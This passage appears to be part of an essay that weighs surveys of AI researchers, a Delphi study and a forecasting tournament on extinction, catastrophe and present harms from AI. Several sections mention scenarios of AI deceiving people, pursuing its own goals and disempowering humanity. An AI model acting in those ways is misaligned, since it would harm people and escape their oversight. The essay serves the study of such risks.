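The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

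Whether extreme risks distract policymakers from present harms matters more than whether they distract the public, because the public doesn't write budgets. Answering that question would require comparing grants, official posts and parliamentary time before and after 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

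Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to hold the public's attention long enough to monopolise it.

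### Researchers who worry about several things at once

AI researchers also seem able to worry about many dangers together. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues described 11 scenarios to 1,345 respondents and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
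| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The five shares add up to 382%, so the average respondent was seriously concerned about nearly four of the five. More than 30% were seriously concerned about each of the other six scenarios, so the average across all 11 was more than five. Concern about one danger evidently doesn't prevent concern about another, although rating the dangers didn't require respondents to choose between them, as dividing a budget would.

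Loss of control over AI was not among the top five concerns in a survey whose median respondent gave extinction or something as bad a 5% chance. The two results are compatible, since a respondent may give "extreme concern" to a moderate harm that is certain and "substantial concern" to an enormous one that is unlikely. The top five also includes a harm that is not known to have happened, the killing of large numbers of people with tools such as AI-designed viruses. As many respondents were seriously concerned about such tools as about dictators.

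### How present harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes the distraction argument's assumption that present harms and existential risks are different things. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity, the "decisive" hypothesis. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

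Suppose that over ten years forged recordings make people distrust all news, automated fraud makes them afraid to bank online, and repeated cyberattacks leave hospitals and power companies short of money. People could live with any one of these problems alone. Then a serious epidemic arrives, many people take the official warnings for fakes, hospitals lose electricity, and the government can't organise a response. No machine has tried to take control, and no single decision caused the collapse. This differs from the gradual loss of control that Krueger fears, in which society may go on working smoothly but people no longer run it.

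The separation that Kasirzadeh questions is common among specialists. She cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of bias in AI, and that he did not regard hers as "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of the problems that Gebru's field studies could become existentially serious. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's AI can magnify existential risks from other sources. For instance, AI that controls no missiles could still make nuclear war more likely by spreading false reports of a missile launch.

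The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that society would never recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and Germany and Japan rebuilt within decades of 1945. Kasirzadeh expects worse because modern economies and institutions depend on one another, so failures can spread between them. This argument is partly convincing, since Germany and Japan had outside help that a worldwide collapse would rule out. But a collapse that lasted two centuries would still be a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. Kasirzadeh also leaves aside how to set the threshold at which accumulated harm becomes critical. Without a defined threshold, nobody can say how close society is to reaching it, and the hypothesis is hard to refute.

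If the hypothesis is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Soon after the Nature editorial, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people should discuss both kinds of danger, and that fixing current problems could help to prevent extinction. Brauner also worked on the 2023 ESPAI.

Even if the hypothesis is right, some present harms would still compete with extreme risks for attention. A hiring program that rejects qualified women is unjust, but it probably does little to make the collapse of civilisation more likely. Someone who cared about present harms only because they could lead to catastrophe would put most of their effort into preventing propaganda and cyberattacks, and much less into preventing discrimination. Researchers who study discrimination want people to fix it because it is wrong, so they may not welcome support from someone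 who ranks it by how much it contributes to catastrophe.

### Twenty-four risks on one list

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts published in June 2026, comes closest to putting both kinds of danger on one list. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland led the study, which covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale defines the levels for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

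| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Interference in elections |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
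| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

The experts answered for two futures. In one, companies and governments take no new measures against AI's risks. In the other, they take practical, cost-effective ones. The five risks with the highest average severity, if nobody takes new measures, were these:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with new measures |
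|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information that AI spreads unintentionally | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order within the five means almost nothing, because the averages differ by 0.05 points at most. The mixture matters more, since the list includes both superhuman deception and ordinary false information. The five risks that stayed above 10% even with new measures are also mixed: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). AI that pursues its own goals, the danger at the centre of the extinction debate, fell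 to 9%, so these experts thought that, with new measures, it was less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI's effect on the environment.

That comparison is weak evidence of which danger is worse, because "catastrophic" covers such different events. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. By that standard, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of more than 10 trillion dollars, which is over a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert on unemployment may have been thinking of a costly recession and an expert on weapons of a pandemic, and both would have put their points in the same row. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity avoids this problem because it counts only deaths.

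The team acknowledges that the columns may not match, and that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The change left a gap, so a loss of 50 billion dollars doesn't fall into any level.

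The study also leaves unclear whether the experts counted all harm involving AI or only the harm AI adds. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asks how different the probabilities would be if they covered every cause of harm rather than just AI. If they would hardly change, the experts may have been estimating the chance of a recession or a cyberattack in which AI plays some part, as it soon will in almost everything. One of the experts also asked which harm to count.

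#### Who the experts were

The team found its experts by emailing people in a database it had compiled, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks, and posting a form where people could nominate themselves. It invited 826 people through the first two routes, which it could track, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the group also included risk managers from banks and other large firms.

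These respondents study AI's risks, so, like the safety specialists, they may have chosen the field because they were worried. They also rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and the groups were often small. For example, 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 125 for AI that pursues its own goals. If specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, every figure on the list could be too high. The ranking could also be wrong, because a different group produced each figure.

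As a partial check on this, the study also asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, whatever their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. As in the London survey, no single worry dominated. The experts' concerns didn't always match their severity ratings. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

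#### Three rounds

The first round took place in September 2025, and two rounds of revision followed in October and November. The advantage over an ordinary survey is that respondents can correct their answers if they misread a definition or overlooked an argument.

The paper gives no figure for how far the ratings moved, so it is hard to tell how much this helped. The questionnaire showed people their earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If those who left included people who found the exercise too alarmist, the final averages would be too high, and the experts would seem to agree more than they did.

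The discussion didn't produce agreement about the worst outcomes. Most experts expected at least substantial harm, but they differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". The published probabilities are averages, which don't show this disagreement. The team also warns against combining the probabilities, because the risks overlap. A virus designed with AI, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so 18 risks with a chance of at least 10% each don't make a catastrophe almost certain.

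The experts agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, they gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. This suggests that extreme risks and present harms need not always compete. A developer that stops criminals from stealing or misusing its model reduces fraud, propaganda and the risk of a biological attack at the same time. The same safeguards would do little about unemployment or the concentration of power. The team looks to competition policy and protections for workers to address those, so a ministry with a small budget still has to choose which risks to work on.

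## How wording and sampling shape the answers

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some researchers replied that the survey had created the alarm it reported. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections to the 2023 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI. He read the questions and declined because he thought many reflected the outlook of people who already fear extinction. He objected in particular to questions that require respondents to assume HLMI will exist. Not every researcher expects that, and Dietterich argues that almost any answer given on this assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

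Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complains that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the greatest threats to humanity. In their criticism of the survey, O'Donovan and colleagues also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

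The survey's results partly test the first two objections. AI Impacts told respondents to assume HLMI only in the question with five outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't include that assumption, and their medians were no lower and their means were higher. The assumption therefore doesn't explain the 5% median, although Dietterich is right that nobody should quote an answer that depends on it without saying so. As for van Erven's complaint, one of the direct questions named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10% rather than 5%. Describing a full chain of events might have lowered the answers by making respondents consider every step, but naming this one cause seems to have raised them.

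Being asked about extinction may suggest to respondents that sensible people take the idea seriously. Those who consider it absurd can answer 0%, but someone with no firm view may feel that 0% would look rash. In 2023 about half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. AI Impacts cites this in the survey's defence, but it would be more useful to know whether the two groups gave different answers.

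Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and here he is surely right. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies that the guesses are useful anyway. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false even if every respondent's estimate of the danger is wrong.

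She is more critical of how people summarise the results, because she thinks respondents may have put most of their probability on disempowerment and little on literal extinction. A headline about AI wiping out humanity may therefore describe something most of them consider much less likely than 5%.

### Invitations, payment and missing answers

Grace answers other critics in AI Impacts' FAQ. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Recipients could still guess more about the survey if they recognised the organisers or followed links to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and each version drew responses from 8% to 9% of recipients before reminders. She acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitations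 too.

Paying people to respond should also bring in those who don't care about the subject, although the money will tempt a student more than a well-paid engineer. In 2023 AI Impacts offered 50 dollars to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another of the same size. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that it could ask more questions without making anyone's questionnaire longer. Some critics saw that only a few hundred people had answered certain questions and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped them. A random quarter of a group has the same views as the whole group on average, so asking fewer people mainly increases the margin of error. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question they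 skipped most often asked when AI could replace AI researchers, and 90% answered it.

Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. Grace calculates that if the least worried 5% had left early and the next least worried 5% had skipped the direct question about extinction, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

Her calculation leaves out people who opened the questionnaire but answered nothing, about 15% of those who opened it. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Suppose they all left in disgust and would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. The share of people giving it at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, because many people abandon questionnaires when they run out of time,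 but it shows that these dropouts could affect whether the median reaches 5%.

The nearly perfect response rate for the question with five outcomes is also less impressive than it looks, because respondents couldn't continue without answering it. A sceptic had to give a probability for extinction or quit the survey.

Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She also says that AI Impacts spends much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias, so it would be strange to introduce bias to suit the funders. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but funders can also influence research by choosing people who share their interests. That may be why a large survey about extinction exists at all, though it doesn't explain why the surveyed researchers answer 5% rather than 0%. Grace and colleagues also registered their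 analysis in advance and published the questionnaire and the anonymised answers, which is a better safeguard because even a hostile researcher can check their work.

The London survey's best-known question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", assumes that the respondent is worried, and only 1.4% of the answers rejected that assumption. The wording could suggest worries to respondents, just as questions about extinction may suggest fear of extinction.

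### Small changes in wording

When respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. In 2023, the mean answer was 19.4% for the version about control and 16.2% for the general version. Given the number of respondents and the spread of their answers, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred if the wording made no difference.

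Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general version lowered the mean to 14.4%. A time limit should lower the estimate, but this drop is small enough to be chance. Respondents may expect nearly all of the danger to come within 100 years, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

These effects amount to a few percentage points. Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines would match people, which Grace and colleagues asked for in two formats. Half the respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The others gave the number of years until its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The two formats should produce the same forecast, since someone who sees a 50% chance within 20 years should also say it will take 20 years to reach 50%. But the 50% point was 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities and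 17 years away for the group that gave years. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" made an even larger difference.

| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates at which the forecasts reach 50% are 69 years apart. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers separately, and tried to think of an occupation that machines would take over late. Picturing a surgeon at work probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The team mentions another possible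 cause: only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Anyone who cites 2047 as the date when researchers expect machines to overtake people should also cite 2116, since the first date comes from a question about tasks and the second from a question about occupations. Changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording stays nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

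#### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as college graduates and report a gap of nearly a million times for existential risk from AI.

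One of the examples was a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median respondent in the second group therefore thought extinction was 50 times less likely than that.

If AI researchers behaved in the same way, ESPAI's 5% would mean almost nothing. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as careless ways of writing a tiny number. And researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates, when they would be expected to give lower ones if the 5% were a mistake that people corrected on reflection.

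Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because the people in the experiment did what she considers unnatural. Those who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%, while similar people gave 1 in 15 million in the other format. Researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but that experience may not help much when they estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

The experiment doesn't show that the lower figure is better. The institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, and examples of freak accidents could pull answers down just as a scale from 0 to 100 could pull them up. The lower estimate also seems too low. If the chance of extinction before 2100 were 1 in 15 million and the risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. AI Impacts could learn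 a lot by giving a random half of its next respondents the odds format, with and without examples.

#### The 23% that was not a probability

Even careful pollsters can misreport what their questions measured. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The 23% was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best match for progress by then.

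The institute asked the question in this roundabout way so that it could score the forecasts. It can count the panel's choices in 2030, whereas there is no objective way to settle whether progress was "rapid". The drawback is that the answer depends on what panelists think of each other as well as on what they think of AI.

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because some colleagues are easily impressed. The share she expects to choose "rapid" is therefore 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Reading that figure as her probability of rapid progress would more than double her actual estimate.

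*A major flaw* first complained that the report left out the words "best matching", and on 20 November added that the figures weren't probabilities at all. One of the report's authors had at first defended presenting them as probabilities. The institute had corrected the text by 2 December, but some panelists may have misread the question the same way the institute did. If so, the 23% is still an average of answers to two different questions.

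The post also criticises the descriptions of each rate of progress. Under "slow" progress, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post's author considered this close to AGI and worried that calling it slow would lead panelists to expect too much. The institute's author replied that panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level.

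### What the other 85% might think

Wording affects the answers of people who respond, but most people invited to take part don't respond. In the 2023 ESPAI 15% responded, and about 40% of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Out of every 100 people invited, then, 15 responded and six gave at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85 would have given at least 10%, to 91%, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires either an assumption about the people who didn't respond or a higher response rate, so inviting more people wouldn't be enough by itself.

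Neither extreme is believable. To reach 6%, every worried researcher would have had to respond, along with fewer than one in ten of the rest. What matters is how strongly researchers' views affect whether they respond. If worried researchers are *r* times as likely to respond as the others, and a share *s* of the respondents are worried, the share among everyone invited is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 40%, this gives:

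| How likely worried researchers are to respond, compared with the others | Share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.6 times as likely | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

Grace and colleagues looked for clues about *r* by comparing public information on random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. The largest difference was that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, a factor of about 1.6. If fear of extinction raised or lowered the chance of responding by the same factor, the true share would be between 29% and 52%. This range is a guess, but the invitation didn't mention extinction, so it would be surprising if views about extinction affected people's decisions to respond much more than where they work did.

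The comparison also shows how nonresponse might have affected the results. Women were 66% as likely as average to respond and tend to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. Researchers who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% rather than 5%, so more responses from them would probably have raised the estimates. Industry and academic researchers had the same median.

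People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. This fits the view of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that she thinks such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She also objects that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from AI ethics conferences. Adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the results, but none of them specialises in ethics, so this does little to answer her objection.

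#### Interest in the subject

Respondents' interest in the subject provides another check for bias in the sample. Only 10.3% said that they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. If all of them were campaigners for AI safety who put the danger at 10% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents at 10% or more from 40% to 33%. AI Impacts also reports that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that median by flooding the survey.

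But removing people who were too eager to respond doesn't make up for the absence of people like Dietterich, who refused because they disliked the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them mentioned fearing the consequences of such research. These responses are too few to show how common principled refusals are.

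Two related figures in the January 2024 version of the paper may conflict. One table shows that 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Another gives a median of 5% for respondents who had "thought more". If both tables describe the same people, the figures can't both be right, because the median must be above 10% when 71% of the group answered above 10%.

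These checks support the claim that a sizable minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, but they give weaker support to the median of 5%. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would make up only half of the field, and any stronger effect would put the true median below 5%. Grace calls it highly implausible that strongly motivated researchers account for the median. She is probably right, but the survey would also overstate the median if ordinary researchers who are more worried were slightly more likely to respond. The true median might then be 2% or 3%, which would still be worrying.

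### Comparing response rates

Grace compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, report 7.6%. Their figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% includes only people whose answers they analysed. Grace's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question and excludes the 1,607 invitations that failed to arrive. To make the surveys comparable, the table gives both rates as shares of all the addresses used.

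| | ESPAI 2023 | London survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | about 2,640 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |

The gap is smaller than Grace suggests, but ESPAI still got about two and a half times as many finished questionnaires per address. Much of this is probably because AI Impacts paid its respondents and sent at least four reminders, while the London team paid nothing and sent two. Grace also criticises the London team for leaving out a fifth of its finished questionnaires. The team says it used only those from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which may explain the omissions.

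A 15% response rate is not low for such a survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but it led them to expect about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. This shows that AI Impacts got people to respond about as well as other pollsters do, but not that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

Critics who reject ESPAI because of its response rate would also have to reject the finding that about 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. That figure is based on roughly 126 of 3,718 answers, drawn from a list of 99,516 people. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer, the true share of the list could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

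### An audience that chose itself

A survey with a high response rate can still be biased if the people surveyed chose to be in the group. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin, who chaired the discussion, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. The first survey had 129 responses, a rate of about 72%, nearly five times ESPAI's.

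*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 people who answered both before and after Soares spoke. Their mean estimate was already 50.5% before the talk. Self-selection probably explains most of that high figure, but the wording may also have raised it. Soares and Kestin told the audience to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", whereas ESPAI's respondents were free to expect that governments would step in.

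Selection is easier to see when different groups answer the same question. Several pollsters have asked, in the same words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the 89 people at Harvard in 2026, 93% agreed before the talk. In a July 2023 poll of American voters 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. Opinions may have shifted between 2024 and 2026, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points at the same university.

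The talk and discussion lasted about an hour, and afterwards the mean estimate had risen to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

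In 2023, 621 ESPAI respondents said they had given the subject little or very little thought. If an hour of discussion can move newcomers' estimates by 12 points, these respondents' estimates are probably easy to move too.

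## Where forecasters with a track record differ from AI specialists

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on who answers and how pollsters word the question, so some researchers have turned to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The rest did unusually well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which is evidence of skill because people who do well by luck usually fall back to the average the next year.

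Few superforecasters chose their occupation because they feared AI or hoped to build it, so their answers avoid a bias that complicates the specialists' answers. Hadshar, who summarized superforecasters' views on AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that they may be less prone to groupthink. But the same summary notes little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events, and forecasting extinction from AI involves all three.

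### A short record and a long forecast

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who gives it 60% scores 0.16. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, since otherwise nobody will be left to score them. If it survives to 2100, someone who put extinction by then at 0.38% scores about 0.00001, and someone who put it at 3% scores 0.0009. That difference is roughly 80 times smaller than the one between 60% and 70% on a single ordinary question.

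A record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of whether someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.4% risk. To test that skill, a pollster would need forecasts of hundreds of unlikely events, and would have to assume that skill at predicting coups and bank failures carries over to AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, similarly argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these risks because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and because short-run events that predict the long-run outcome are hard to find.

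Good forecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before. This works well for wars and elections, because most years resemble the one before. But a forecaster in 1935 who asked how often a single bomb had destroyed a city would have found no cases. Still, most of the unprecedented disasters that people predict never happen, so past frequency is a reasonable starting point, though it is hard to know how far to move from it.

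### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global dangers. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar's summary lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which can't be right, because it also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters.

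Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they worked with teams of other forecasters. The institute offered prizes for good reasons, especially those that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It also wanted to reward accurate forecasts but couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. For example, if Ana believed the chance of extinction was 5% but expected the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%, she would enter both numbers and be scored on the second.

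The table gives the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
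| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Their figure for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but both are tiny, and the superforecasters' is one in a million. Neither group's figures are directly comparable with ESPAI's median of 5%, because the tournament did not count a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines.

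The definition of extinction also shaped the arguments. Sceptics pointed out that an AI system would have to find and kill almost everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to tribes with no outside contact, twice as many survivors as the definition allows. Another team compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't bother to exterminate because they aren't a threat. More worried participants replied that the killing needn't be deliberate, since a system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, for example.

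These arguments probably explain only a small part of the gap. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by their 2.13% for catastrophe suggests they thought an AI catastrophe would have about an 18% chance of ending in extinction. The same calculation for the experts gives 25%. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the two results are close. The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

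#### Did the superforecasters simply expect AI to take longer?

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy to a similar degree. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high under this shared assumption, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive can't fully explain the gap.

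Hadshar's summary describes the superforecasters' answer as a more than fourfold increase in the risk of extinction from AI, but the question it quotes asks for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. During the tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and experts of all kinds had put it at 6%. The later question produced the same figures. If respondents took that question literally, some or all of the increase could come from nuclear war and engineered diseases.

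#### How little the debate changed

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions, but the two groups did not agree. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Months of argument hardly moved people who had already formed a view, although newcomers' estimates shifted by 12 points in an hour at Harvard.

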